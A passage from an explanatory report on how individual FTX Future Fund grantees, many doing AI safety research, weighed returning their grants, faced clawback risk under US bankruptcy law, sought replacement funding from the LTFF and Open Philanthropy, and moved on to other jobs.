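It was also unclear how much of the money FTX had stolen. Some commenters thought that the exchange was legitimate until about the middle of 2022 and that earlier grants might not have come from stolen money. Another outsider had written a forum post, *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, and one reply suggested that a fair repayment might be only 20% of each grant. The outsider answered that FTX seemed to have mixed customers' deposits with its own money from the start, so it had probably never had honest profits to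 give away. Van Nostrand's grants date from the summer of 2022, so the argument about earlier grants does little to help her.

Waiting before paying was reasonable, though. In November 2022 nobody knew whether returned money would reach customers, and a grantee who sent it back without a release might have had to pay twice. An opinion piece in CoinDesk (2023), a crypto news site, called it depressing that grantees were talking about setting money aside instead of returning it. That was a little unfair, since money set aside was still available for the customers, although the complaint would have been fair about anyone who treated the delay as permission to spend.

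### A grantee with savings and a grantee without

The amount to return varies widely between these views. For example, a hypothetical researcher receives $36,000 for six months of AI safety work. By the time of the bankruptcy, she has spent $14,000 and has $22,000 left, of which she will owe $6,000 in tax. She lives on $4,000 a month.

| View | What she would return |
|---|---|
| Thurgood, at first | $36,000, so she would have to find $14,000 elsewhere |
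| Thurgood, after narrowing the demand | $22,000 |
| Van Nostrand | $16,000, or less if it would cause real hardship |
| Yudkowsky, if she still does the work | Nothing |
| Yudkowsky, if she can no longer do it | At most $18,000, once it is clear that customers will get it |

Yudkowsky's last figure lets the freelancer keep a month's living costs while she looks for a job. He and van Nostrand disagreed most about work a grantee had not yet done. He thought a grantee who still meant to do the work could keep the money, while van Nostrand thought doing the work would reward the theft. Her main reason was that FTX claimed to be making money in order to do good, so good people should deny it that benefit to discourage the next person who thinks of cheating for a good cause. Yudkowsky called this a valid consideration, but he wanted to leave returning the money to people who could afford to, perhaps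 a future EA billionaire.

If the researcher has savings, the case for giving up the $16,000 is strong. She has kept her pay for the work she did, and she can afford to stop. The remaining argument for keeping the money is that her research is worth more than the depositors' money, but she should not accept that argument from anyone who was holding her own savings. Van Nostrand was in the researcher's position, and on both her view and Yudkowsky's she had good reason to give up the $6,600.

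For someone without savings, the same $16,000 is four months of rent and food. Anthony Fleming, who answered sawyer's question on the first day, was in roughly this position, unemployed and living on his FTX grant. He thought returning the money would be very good in principle if it reached the people FTX owed, but complicated for anyone who needed it to survive. Another commenter pointed out that somebody would face hardship either way, and guessed that losing $10,000 would hurt the typical depositor more than the typical grantee.

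That is a reason to keep the hardship exception small. Jason thought a spell of unemployment or a moderate fall in savings did not necessarily count as hardship, and that a grantee should keep only the minimum needed to avoid hardship. If the hypothetical researcher kept three months of living costs while she looked for paid work, she would still have $4,000 to set aside, and hardship does not justify spending that money on finishing the project.

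Jason added that if the EA community wanted to give grantees longer to find another job in the movement, it should pay for that itself instead of expecting depositors to. Michael St. Jules, another commenter, went further and proposed that large funders repay FTX money on behalf of individuals, using their budgets for the cause each grant had supported, so that nobody could shift money between causes by committing fraud. Either plan would have suited people without savings much better than appealing to their consciences. Open Philanthropy partly met this need by letting grantees who wanted to set their FTX money aside apply for funding. Researchers who got a replacement grant that way no longer had hardship as a reason to spend FTX's money.

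## Small grantees and the threat of repayment, 2022 to 2024

Whatever grantees thought they owed FTX's customers, they also needed to know whether the FTX estate could make them repay their grants. American bankruptcy law gave the estate an arguable claim against almost anyone the Future Fund had paid, but for two years nobody could tell grantees whether it would pursue someone over a $20,000 grant.

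### Why the 90-day rule fits grants badly

Early advice and press coverage of the grants, including Howcroft's article, focused on payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy because of the rule on preferences. A failing company may pay off one favoured lender or supplier and leave the rest with nothing. Section 547 of the federal bankruptcy law, *Title 11* of the U.S. Code, lets the estate recover such a payment and share the money among all the creditors.

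In a 1991 case, the U.S. Supreme Court listed five conditions for a preference:

1. The payment benefited a creditor.
2. It was for a debt the company already owed.
3. The company was insolvent at the time.
4. The payment came within 90 days before the bankruptcy.
5. It gave the creditor a larger share than they would otherwise have received.

A pure gift does not meet the first two requirements for a preference claim, because the recipient is not a creditor and the gift does not settle a debt. One forum commenter who had talked to lawyers in November 2022 said the lawyers thought preference claims against Future Fund grantees were very unlikely, though the commenter was unsure of having understood them. Open Philanthropy's counsel sounded more worried, and expected that anyone paid by a bankrupt FTX company since mid-August would probably be asked to return the money. But she was predicting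 only a request, which the estate could make without a strong case.

Some grants were more than gifts, because a binding agreement might make the payment count as settling a debt. If a grantee had signed one on 1 September and FTX paid on 20 September, the debt would have been 19 days old. Oddly, the rule would then put a grantee with a firm contract at more risk than one with a vague promise. The rule has exceptions. One covers payments in the ordinary course of business, and a bankruptcy professional on the forum thought it was likely to apply to grants. Another protected anyone whose payments came to less than $7,575, which would have included some students on summer grants.

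### The two-year rule

The greater danger came from section 548 of the U.S. Code's bankruptcy title, on fraudulent transfers. It applies to payments made in the two years before the filing, so it reached back to 11 November 2020 and covered every grant the Future Fund ever made. Despite the name, the recipient need not have done anything wrong. The estate can win in either of two ways:

- It can prove that the company made the payment with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors.
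- It can show that the company received "less than a reasonably equivalent value" in exchange and was insolvent when it paid, or in similar financial trouble.

The second way needs no creditor and no earlier debt, so it applies easily to gifts. When a company pays someone $30,000 to do AI safety research and publish it for everybody, it gets nothing its creditors can sell, unlike when it buys a $3,000 laptop. Some people on the forum suggested that FTX had still received value, such as a better reputation or the grantee's promise to use the money as agreed. A commenter replied that charitable work did not restore FTX's finances, which is what a bankruptcy court cares about. That objection is probably right for most research grants.

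Good faith was only a partial defence, since an innocent recipient may keep the money to the extent that they gave value to the company. The law departs from Yudkowsky's comparison of grantees with a plumber, because the plumber gave FTX value by fixing its pipes. The exception for charity did not help either, because it covers donations by a "natural person" to a qualifying charity or religious body. The FTX companies were not natural persons, and an individual researcher was not a charity.

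Grantees had some arguments against repayment. According to Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm, the estate has to prove insolvency in a fraudulent-transfer case, whereas a court presumes it in a preference case. If the estate relies on intent to defraud, it needs clear and convincing evidence of that intent.

Many grantees also hoped that the route the money had taken would protect them. Some grants came from the FTX Foundation's nonprofit company, which had not filed for bankruptcy with the other FTX companies. A commenter under *Process for returning FTX funds announced* thought the estate could still establish a claim against the foundation and then pursue the grantees as the next people to receive the money. The first step looked easy to the commenter because several of the foundation's directors had taken part in the fraud. The FTX Examiner (2024), a lawyer whom the bankruptcy court appointed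 to review the investigations into FTX, repeated a finding by FTX's new management that some of the bank accounts behind the foundation's grants had mixed customers' money with company money, which made the estate's case stronger.

No court seems to have ruled on how any of this applied to an individual with a single grant. Someone who had dealt with the estate wrote on the forum that even out-of-court settlements depended on what both sides thought a single judge in Delaware would decide.

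### A July grant and a September grant

Suppose two researchers each received $30,000 from an FTX company for six months of work, one on 20 July, before the 90-day period began on 13 August, and the other on 20 September.

| | Paid 20 July | Paid 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Days before the bankruptcy | 114 | 52 |
| Exposed as a preference | No | Only if FTX already owed her the money |
| Exposed as a fraudulent transfer | Yes | Yes |
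| Estate's last day to sue | 11 November 2024 | 11 November 2024 |

The September researcher is worse off, but not by much. If her grant was a gift, the estate would have to use the two-year rule against her, as it would against the July researcher. The date might still matter because insolvency would be easier to prove for September than for early in the year, but July is probably too late for that to help the July researcher. A grantee who spent freely because her money had arrived before 13 August was therefore relying on a cutoff that hardly applied to her.

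The last row of the table concerns the estate's deadline for going to court, which is separate from the two-year look-back that determines which payments it can challenge. Bloomberg Law's *The Toolbox*, a guide for bankruptcy lawyers, cautions against confusing the two. The deadline is normally two years from the start of the case, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022.

### From voluntary returns to demand letters

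On 19 December 2022 the estate announced that several recipients had approached it about returning money. According to CoinDesk's *FTX Will Look to Retrieve Voluntary Payments From Third Parties* (2022), the estate intended to sue recipients who did not return the money voluntarily, and to seek interest from the date of each suit. It also warned that recipients who gave the money to charity might still have to repay it.

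A commenter under *Process for returning FTX funds announced* noticed that, under the wording on interest, grantees could safely wait because none would accrue before a suit. Tax, however, was a reason to hurry. An American freelancer who earned the grant in 2022 and repaid it in 2023 might owe self-employment tax for 2022, about $4,200 on $30,000, and get none of it back. The commenter was not confident about this and suggested asking a tax lawyer before 31 December. That was 12 days away, and Open Philanthropy's legal team did not plan to send out its list of lawyers until after the holidays.

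The same commenter looked for precedents in the bankruptcy of Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud collapsed in 2008. They were mixed:

- Madoff's trustee had dropped, or decided not to bring, 533 claims because of hardship.
- He had settled with Hadassah, a charity, for about 58% of what he could have claimed, so that a hospital would not have to close.
- But his usual benchmark for people who had acted in good faith was 95%.

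The hardship cases most resembled the situation of someone living on a grant. However, the commenter thought the hardship programme had been a novelty, and FTX's managers had not promised one.

In February 2023 the estate asked recipients of FTX payments to return them by the end of the month, without mentioning the Future Fund. Howcroft's article on grantees that April described a student in the United States who had received more than $150,000 and was trying to return it. The student would not describe the process, and it is unknown whether they succeeded. Mark Felger, a lawyer whom about a dozen recipients had contacted, said that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand and that many planned to "sit tight". He could not tell how hard the estate would pursue the smaller claims. Even these may have been very large by the standards of most individual grantees, since the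 recipients who contacted him had each received at least $100,000.

The estate then asked the court to let it settle smaller disputes without a full court procedure for each one, according to CryptoSlate. It first proposed a limit of $10 million per claim, then lowered it to $7 million after the U.S. Trustee, a government official who oversees bankruptcies, objected. Donations were among the thousands of possible claims, and every grant to an individual was far below either limit.

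Letters to small grantees followed, probably after April 2023. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy's counsel, who posts on the forum as Molly, wrote that she knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters. She did not say how many were individuals rather than small organisations. Landis Rath & Cobb, a smaller firm working alongside the estate's main lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell, was handling the low-value claims.

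She had warned in November 2022 that a small grant would not protect anyone from a letter, because letters cost next to nothing to send. A letter was not a court order, so the recipient could pay, negotiate, dispute the claim or wait to see whether a lawsuit followed. Ignoring a lawsuit would have been much more dangerous, since a court can rule against a defendant who does not respond, even one with a good defence.

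### What the examiner found

The FTX Examiner filed his report on 23 May 2024. Sullivan & Cromwell had given him a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. This is several times the Future Fund's count from June 2022, so the list must include many donations made outside the Future Fund. The firm had contacted over 300 nonprofits that had received a total of more than $200 million. It had collected about $70 million from over 50 of them without going to court, an average of up to $1.4 million each.

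They had started with the largest donations, moved on to the next largest, and then brought in Landis for the smaller ones. For the smallest, they concluded that further action would probably cost more than it recovered.

This was the best news small grantees had received in 18 months, but it was hard to use because the examiner did not give a cutoff. Molly did not know the cutoff either, and she was unsure how far to change her view because she knew of so many letters to people who had received under $50,000. She suggested that anyone working with a bankruptcy lawyer over a letter tell the lawyer about the finding. The estate had a reason not to publish a figure, since everyone below it would have stopped negotiating.

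Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of several EA groups, had earlier agreed to repay all the money it received from FTX in 2022. In a forum thread started by Habryka, a commenter pointed to a passage in the court papers for the American half of that settlement, which described suing the many smaller recipients of Effective Ventures' onward grants as uneconomical. The settlement itself probably protected those recipients, because the estate had already recovered the money once. About $750,000 of the repaid money had been for the LTFF.

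### The lawsuits of November 2024

The estate filed most of its known suits over donations in the last days before the deadline. Counts vary, probably because cases were still appearing on the court's docket. The Block's *FTX sues exploiter who filed bankruptcy claim, Scaramucci, Storybook Brawl developers* reported about 25. Keely (2024) reported roughly 30 in *FTX Targets Scaramucci, PACs, Law Firm In Wave Of Suits*, and White, who writes a crypto industry newsletter, reported more than 30.

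The individuals these reports name include a bank chairman, a trader who had exploited FTX, and the financier Anthony Scaramucci. None of them was a small grantee. According to White, the political committees and nonprofits among the defendants had received hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

On 8 November, the estate sued Spartz Philanthropies for $571,000, according to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Spartz Philanthropies* (2024). The organisation also operated as Nonlinear, which had offered bridge money to stranded grantees.

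In May 2024, the estate had already sued two organisations close to AI safety: the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. The docket, in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), shows a filing fee of only $350, but the cost of paying lawyers after filing would have deterred the estate from suing someone over $20,000.

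The FTX estate also sued two people who had worked for the FTX Foundation, Nick Beckstead and Ross Rheingans-Yoo, over investments and donations in the life sciences. The FTX Examiner recorded a settlement with every defendant except Bankman-Fried. In January 2026, Rheingans-Yoo was still in a separate dispute with the estate over $650,000 that he wanted to go to a nonprofit, which Bloomberg Law covered in *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). He was claiming money from FTX as a former employee, so his case is weak evidence about the risk to grantees.

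There is no known case of the estate suing an individual over a Future Fund research grant. Journalists could have missed one, since they had little reason to cover a suit over $30,000. But such a suit would have made little financial sense, as the estate's lawyers had already decided that the smallest donations were not worth pursuing.

After the deadline, Open Philanthropy's counsel told grantees that the estate could have tried to extend it but apparently had not. Anyone the estate had not sued should now be safe, unless they had signed a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the deadline while the two sides negotiate. Neither receiving a demand letter nor replying to one paused the deadline. Grantees who had ignored a letter were therefore in a better position than those who had signed a tolling agreement, although nobody could have been sure of that when the letters came.

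### Grantees outside the United States

The Future Fund paid people in many countries, and those outside the United States faced a risk that was smaller but harder to estimate. The estate could sue a foreign grantee in Delaware. The grantee would then have had to hire an American lawyer to argue that the court had no jurisdiction, or stay away and probably lose by default. To collect on a default judgment, the estate would have had to find assets the grantee held in the United States or get a court in the grantee's own country to enforce it. Enforcement abroad takes a lot of legal work and makes sense only for larger sums.

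Foreign law could also leave the question open for longer. In January 2025 a grantee in New Zealand wrote that they would not be totally certain until a six-year limit under New Zealand law had passed. If the six years run from a payment in 2022, they end in 2028. The grantee was not very worried, because New Zealand law offered better defences and they doubted that Sullivan & Cromwell would hire lawyers there to chase "a relatively meagre grant". They recommended the same attitude to anyone abroad whose grant had covered one person's salary and expenses, but thought that people with big grants might want to talk to a local lawyer.

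This surprised another grantee, who had assumed the deadline depended on where the bankruptcy was. Nobody in the thread settled the point. The American deadline limits claims under American bankruptcy law, so the New Zealander's worry was about a claim under some other law. They called it more hypothetical than real, which seems fair.

### Two years of waiting

There was no survey of how grantees behaved while the estate could still sue. The few who described their choices mostly did as little as possible with the money. Open Philanthropy's counsel said that her husband had received a Future Fund grant more than 90 days before the bankruptcy, and that the couple had stopped committing any more of it for the time being. She said the decision was easy because it made very little difference to their finances. Someone living on a grant would have had to find another income to do the same.

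One grantee described how awkward it was to have project money in the bank and be afraid to spend it, and suggested that another donor promise to cover any clawbacks. They later withdrew the idea after learning that these disputes are usually settled by negotiation. A guarantee would have changed the negotiation, presumably because the estate would have less reason to accept partial repayment from a grantee with a rich backer.

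Some kind of insurance would have suited individuals, because they could not spread the risk. Suppose a researcher thought she had a one-in-ten chance of having to repay $30,000. Her expected loss was $3,000, but setting aside that amount would not have covered her, because she would owe either nothing or the full $30,000. A funder with a hundred such grantees could have budgeted for about ten repayments. The researcher had to either keep the full $30,000 or risk a debt she could not pay, and she could not avoid that risk if she had already spent the grant.

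Fear of the estate also kept people from learning from each other. Molly urged readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments. When the estate announced its process for returning money, a forum reader asked anyone who tried it to report back, and nobody in that thread did. Each grantee who received a letter therefore had little idea whether others had replied or what they had paid. This secrecy makes it impossible to know how many individuals gave money back, and the examiner's figure of $70 million covers only nonprofits.

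Some people held on to the money. One grantee asked for the exact legal deadline because they wanted to donate their grant if FTX managed to repay its debts without it. A commenter suggested keeping the money in short-term government bonds in the meantime, which paid decent interest in those years. The grantee who had been surprised by the New Zealander's six-year limit gave away the whole grant, since the deadline had passed and the amount was probably too small to be worth a clawback. They divided it between GiveWell's top charities fund and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty. They did not say what the Future Fund had paid them to do.

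## Applying again: what replacement money individuals could get

Grantees who had lost their FTX money, or had stopped spending it, needed another income, but few AI safety funders took applications from individuals in 2023. Open Philanthropy ran an emergency call for people affected by the collapse, but its regular programme for technical AI safety research had no application form. Ajeya Cotra, who led that programme, wrote in Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team* that she started making grants in October 2022 and was soon working full time on "FTXFF bailout grants", which she did until about late January 2023. Until October 2023, nobody else at Open Philanthropy worked mainly on technical AI safety.

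For an independent researcher, the most obvious place to apply was therefore the LTFF, which took applications at any time.

### What the LTFF paid

From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million, according to Bergal, who chaired the fund. The mean grant was about $37,000, but a few large grants raise that figure. The medians below are calculated from the fund's public list, which omits 52 grantees who asked for privacy.

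| Decision date | Grants on the public list | Grants per month | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2022 | 164 | 16 | $20,000 |
| November and December 2022 | 22 | 11 | $24,000 |
| January to April 2023 | 75 | 19 | $15,000 |

The fund made slightly more grants a month in early 2023 than before the collapse, but the typical grant was smaller. Many of the smallest grants paid for a course, a computer or a conference. People who wanted to do research full time usually got more. Max Kaufmann, an early-career alignment researcher, received a four-month grant of $20,000 in November 2022 and a nine-month grant of $45,000 in March 2023, both worth $5,000 a month. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 for six months of research into the inner workings of decision transformers, a type of AI model.

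Only three grants on the list date from December 2022. The holidays may explain some of the drop, and at least one fund manager was overwhelmed by work on the aftermath of FTX. That month, a forum question titled *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking* cited second-hand reports that the LTFF's sister fund had stopped making grants and had stopped paying some it had already approved. Someone who had applied to that fund a week earlier replied that they especially needed to know whether they would get an answer before the end of the year. Nothing suggests that the LTFF stopped completely, but December was a difficult time to get a quick decision.

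Applications to the LTFF averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The FTX collapse probably explains part of the last increase, but most of the growth came earlier. Even if 90 applications had arrived in each of November and December 2022, the first ten months of that year would have averaged about 65, nearly double the 2021 figure, while the Future Fund was also giving money away. Public interest in AI risk also grew quickly after ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, and probably brought in applicants who had never had an FTX grant.

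### A higher bar, and then a hold

The LTFF accepted half of the applications it fully evaluated, or 37.4% when desk rejections (refusals without a full evaluation) are included. Both rates probably cover only applications that had received a decision, so they may make the fund, which was short of money, look more generous than it was. At the monthly averages Bergal gives, about 1,190 applications arrived during those 16 months, and the 327 grants equal only 27% of that total. Some of the other applicants had withdrawn, and many were presumably still waiting.

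The rates also combine a year when grants were mostly easier to get with a few months when they were harder. The fund's managers scored applications, and at the end of 2022 they raised the score needed for a grant because less money was available for this kind of work. Bergal estimated that 28% of the fund's earlier 2022 grants would not have met the new bar, assuming the managers had scored consistently.

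By July 2023 the fund did not have enough money for all the grants that passed even its new bar. It had $992,871 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month, which left roughly one month of runway. It put about the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold. If the quality of applications had not changed, about 72 of every 100 grants it had made in early 2022 would have passed the new bar, and it would have paid only about 43 of those without delay. Someone with a project good enough for a grant in spring 2022 could therefore have had a worse than even chance of prompt payment for the same project in summer 2023.

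A researcher could apply to both the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, but they were not independent sources of money, because Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. Open Philanthropy's available assets had also lost almost half their value that year (Berger, 2023, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*). The LTFF was trying to rely less on Open Philanthropy and hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year, so an individual's income in the autumn of 2023 could depend on that fundraising. To help with the change, Open Philanthropy promised to give the LTFF two dollars for every dollar from small donors for six months, up to $3.5 million.

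The LTFF's managers often aimed to pay grantees about 70% of what they would earn in a similar industry job in the same place. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought that self-employed people should earn 20–40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. By that measure, a grant at 70% of an industry salary is worth about as much as 50–58% of that salary paid to an employee. After FTX failed, he was undecided about whether the fund should cut stipends substantially to cope better with funding shocks, even if it lost talented people as a result.

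Managers also did not always think another independent grant was the best outcome. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated Bloom's application, liked his early results but encouraged him to apply for jobs at AI safety organisations, because he thought people were generally more productive there. He recommended the grant partly because those jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one.

### Waiting for an answer

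The LTFF's median response time was 29 days. A researcher whose FTX-funded project ended in January 2023 and who applied on February 1 would have had an even chance of an answer by early March. If she lived on $4,000 a month, she would have needed about that much in savings to cover the wait, and more to last until the payment arrived. Some applicants waited much longer. The fund's mean response time over its whole history was 54 days, which suggests that a minority of very slow decisions raised the average.

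One person who applied at the end of April 2023 had received neither a rejection nor notice of a hold about four months later, and had emailed twice without getting a reply. After the applicant raised this publicly, someone from the fund apologised, said they had missed the emails, and sent an explanation. It is unknown whether the applicant had lost FTX money or worked on AI safety.

The delays arose because most of the LTFF's managers did this work for a few hours a week on top of other jobs, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee. The collapse brought more applications and made each decision harder, because funding one person now more often meant rejecting another.

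JJ Hepburn gave the clearest account of what a long wait for a decision could do. Hepburn ran AI Safety Support, a small project that gave newcomers to the field coaching, a newsletter and administrative help. Hepburn was not applying as an independent researcher and did not mention losing an FTX grant, but the project's funding and Hepburn's job depended on the LTFF. The project ran out of money while waiting, and Hepburn announced an indefinite pause in 2023. One commenter blamed the closure entirely on lack of funding, but Hepburn also cited burnout and no longer wanted a grant.

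A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the LTFF had delayed its decision because it was short of money, and that it would already have rejected an application below its normal bar. A few weeks earlier, a potential donor who could have paid for a year of the project had hesitated, assuming that the LTFF had not decided because it knew of some problem. If Hepburn could have explained the delay, the donor might have paid. The LTFF could easily have prevented this misunderstanding by telling applicants about the hold. An individual with one interested donor risked the same misunderstanding, and a researcher with little runway needed to know quickly whether to keep waiting or look for a job.

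Hepburn also thought that funders should treat renewals differently from first applications. One grantee Hepburn knew was rejected for a second year of funding after working on a project for a year, which Hepburn compared to being fired by a manager one had never met. Others told Hepburn that they had received LTFF money but did not apply again because the process had been so unpleasant. People with bad experiences had the most reason to contact Hepburn, so these accounts are poor evidence of how common such experiences were. But because some people who wanted money did not reapply, the number of applications understates demand.

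### Looking for FTX grantees among the recipients

No entry on the LTFF's list describes the recipient as having lost an FTX grant. The collapse comes up only in the managers' remarks, for example about stipends and the higher cost of an earlier grant. Thomas Kwa, Andi Peng and David Xu, who had Future Fund regrants for AI safety research, are not among the LTFF's named grantees. They may have found money or work elsewhere, asked for privacy or not needed a grant.

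A few entries could involve FTX. In February 2023 the fund gave an anonymous person $11,560 as a two-month stipend and "bridge funding" to finish a report on AI governance. Bridge funding covers a gap between two sources of income, which could result from a failed grant or simply from waiting for a job to start. In March, for example, the fund gave another anonymous person $12,000 for two months of living expenses before they joined an American think tank.

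AI Safety Camp is a better match. It had been due $290,000 from the Future Fund, and in December 2022 the LTFF awarded $72,500 to Remmelt Ellen, one of its organisers, for its 2023 programme. That was a quarter of the missing amount. It paid participants' stipends, whereas the FTX grant would have covered part of the directors' pay, so replacement money did not necessarily reach the people who had lost their income.

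The list therefore cannot show how many FTX grantees recovered through the LTFF. It includes only successful applicants, not people who were rejected or gave up waiting. But the grants to people such as Kaufmann do show that an individual could keep working on successive LTFF grants through the worst months of the shortage.

### Open Philanthropy's career transition grants

Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to support the career transition plans of grantees affected by the collapse. This is the only published figure for replacement money that went specifically to individual FTX grantees. Open Philanthropy separately recorded the organisations that received emergency money.

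Open Philanthropy did not itemise what the money paid for. Career transition grants typically cover living costs while someone trains, looks for work or tests a new direction, and these probably did much the same. Suppose a researcher had completed three months of a six-month project when her FTX funding stopped. A grant to finish the project would pay for the other three months, and she would end up with a paper but still need another grant. A transition grant might instead pay for three months of training and job applications, which would improve her chance of a stable income, but she might never finish the paper.

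Transition grants also made sense for a funder that was raising its standards, because Open Philanthropy could decide that a project was no longer worth its cost and still think well of the person doing it. Grantees may not have welcomed the offer, since some had become independent because no employer wanted to fund their idea. Nobody seems to have described receiving one of these grants, so it is unclear whether recipients chose to change course or asked to continue but couldn't.

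The number of recipients is also unknown. The $753,162 in transition grants would have covered about 20 people at the LTFF's mean grant of $37,000, or about 44 at $17,000, the average for the Future Fund's smallest grants. The Future Fund had supported somewhere between fifty and a few hundred individuals, so the transition grants may have reached a large or small share of them. Some individuals may also have received emergency grants to continue their work, which would not count towards the $753,162.

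Open Philanthropy updated the total in March 2024, 16 months after the collapse, without saying whether it had made new grants or corrected the old figure. Berger listed the emergency programme among the highlights of the year's grantmaking but gave no numbers. About five months after the call opened, a reader asked under *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* how many grants it had led to, but no answer appears there. The number of individuals who applied and the number refused are both missing, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

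Applying was quick because applicants submitted the proposal they had already sent to the Future Fund and were told not to write anything new. This would have helped people who had just lost their income, though those approached by a regrantor may have had little in writing to submit.

Grantees with something to sell could also look for customers. In the comments under *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*, Magnuson expected to start charging for his technical support. He would keep the first few hours free, then charge most clients less than the market rate and larger clients the full price. But he noted that his clients often got their money from the same EA funders, so he would still have been partly exposed to the shortage. Alignment theorists had even less opportunity to charge for their work, since there were few buyers for an unfinished theory.

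### What individuals can apply to since the LTFF closed

The LTFF survived the 2023 shortage but announced its closure in August 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's managers explained that they wanted to spend their time on other work and that many more funders now supported AI safety, including with career transition grants. They had also found some of their favourite grants, such as those to individuals, legally difficult to make.

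They planned to give about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and other projects concerned with the long-term future, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The LTFF was still considering pending applications, so those applicants did not have to reapply. If applicants had agreed to let the LTFF share their applications with other funders, it passed them to a new platform called Lightcone Commons.

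Habryka started Lightcone Commons, and individuals can apply to it at any time. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost. The first round was due to pay out $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months. Applicants can reach several donors with one form, which is an improvement on 2023. However, the donors overlap with older ones. They include Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, and the LTFF itself in the first round.

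The Transformative AI Fund is the LTFF's direct successor. It takes applications from individuals at any time, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. More than a third of the LTFF's public grants in early 2023 were below $10,000, so people who need a few thousand dollars for a course or a short project may find it harder to get funded there.

Lowe Lundin runs the new fund full-time, which addresses one cause of the LTFF's delays. At the launch, EA Funds acknowledged that applicants who cannot get money in time may have to choose a safer option because they need an income. It prioritised quick, reliable replies but did not promise a response time, and warned that the first months would be slower. It planned to publish its first quarterly report, with performance figures, before the end of 2026.

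The seed money is about $1 million, a month of spending for the LTFF at its spring 2023 rate, so the fund's size depends on what it can raise. EA Funds expects a large increase in donations from people who have become wealthy through AI. It also thinks the field has plenty of training programmes but too few organisations to employ the people they train, and it wants to help founders start more organisations. Individuals can still apply for six more months of independent research, but they may find it harder to make a case than someone who plans to use the six months to start an organisation.

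## Where independent researchers went next

Public sources show the next job of very few AI safety researchers who received FTX grants. The best-documented cases are Neel Nanda, who joined Google DeepMind about three months after the collapse, and Thomas Kwa, who worked at two nonprofits before moving to OpenAI in 2026. Andi Peng's and David Xu's next positions have not been traced. Two cases are too few to show where grantees usually went, but they are detailed enough to test whether FTX caused these two researchers' moves.

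### Nanda's lost grant and his job at DeepMind

Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal calculations to find out what algorithms it has learned. He already had experience in AI safety when he applied for FTX money. After graduating from Cambridge in 2020, he spent a year on internships at three research groups, including DeepMind. He then worked at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, and left to do research on his own.

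His best-known independent result came from a tiny network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. He explained in *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, that the network treated numbers as angles. It added two numbers by combining their rotations, using trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Nanda had worried that his earlier successes really belonged to other people, and having a result of his own helped convince him to stay in the field.

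An FTX grant that would have paid Nanda fell through. He wrote in a forum comment that Open Philanthropy then covered some of his salary for a fixed period of research, including some work he had already done. Open Philanthropy subtracted from its grant a smaller sum that another grantmaker had given him in the meantime. Nanda thought this was extremely reasonable, since more money would not have made him work for longer.

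Open Philanthropy lists a $70,000 grant for his independent interpretability research. If that is the amount after the subtraction, his full budget was higher, but he did not give the size of the FTX grant. He seems to have lost little money in the end, but he had to work for a while before he was paid.

Nanda was still independent when he recorded an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, but he already expected to join DeepMind's interpretability team around the time it came out. It was released on 4 February 2023, 85 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. He later told 80,000 Hours that he had expected to be an individual researcher at DeepMind. A few months after Nanda arrived, the team's lead unexpectedly stepped down and he took over. He does not seem to have given a public reason for taking the job at DeepMind.

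### Kwa's route through two nonprofits

The FTX Future Fund's June 2022 report included Kwa's three-month grant of $37,500 as an example. His next known position was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI. In an old forum profile, Kwa said he was a research contractor there, working on alignment with a team led by Vivek Hebbar. The profile is undated, so it is unclear whether he started before or after FTX collapsed in November 2022.

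Kwa then worked on several experimental alignment projects with the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso. After that he went to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, first on a trial and then as an engineer. By September 2026 he was at OpenAI. He probably moved that summer, judging by his posts: he shared a piece on METR's website on 9 July and one on OpenAI's on 6 September. In these profiles he gives the order of his jobs but not his reasons for changing them.

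Some Future Fund staff also went to AI companies, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI. Their moves are weak evidence of what happened to the fund's grantees.

### Universities and exits from the field

There is no similarly clear case of an AI safety grantee who lost FTX money and then took a university post or started a doctorate. No named grantee has described leaving AI safety because of the collapse. The closest case is Kettnaker's departure from Cambridge, but he was not working on AI safety.

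The lack of recorded departures is weak evidence that few people left. Nanda's history is easy to find because he leads a well-known team and gives long interviews, and Kwa posts regularly under his own name. A researcher who went back to software engineering in early 2023 had no reason to update a forum profile and was unlikely to be interviewed about the move on a podcast. A search that starts from public profiles will therefore overrepresent people who did well.

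### Whether FTX caused the moves

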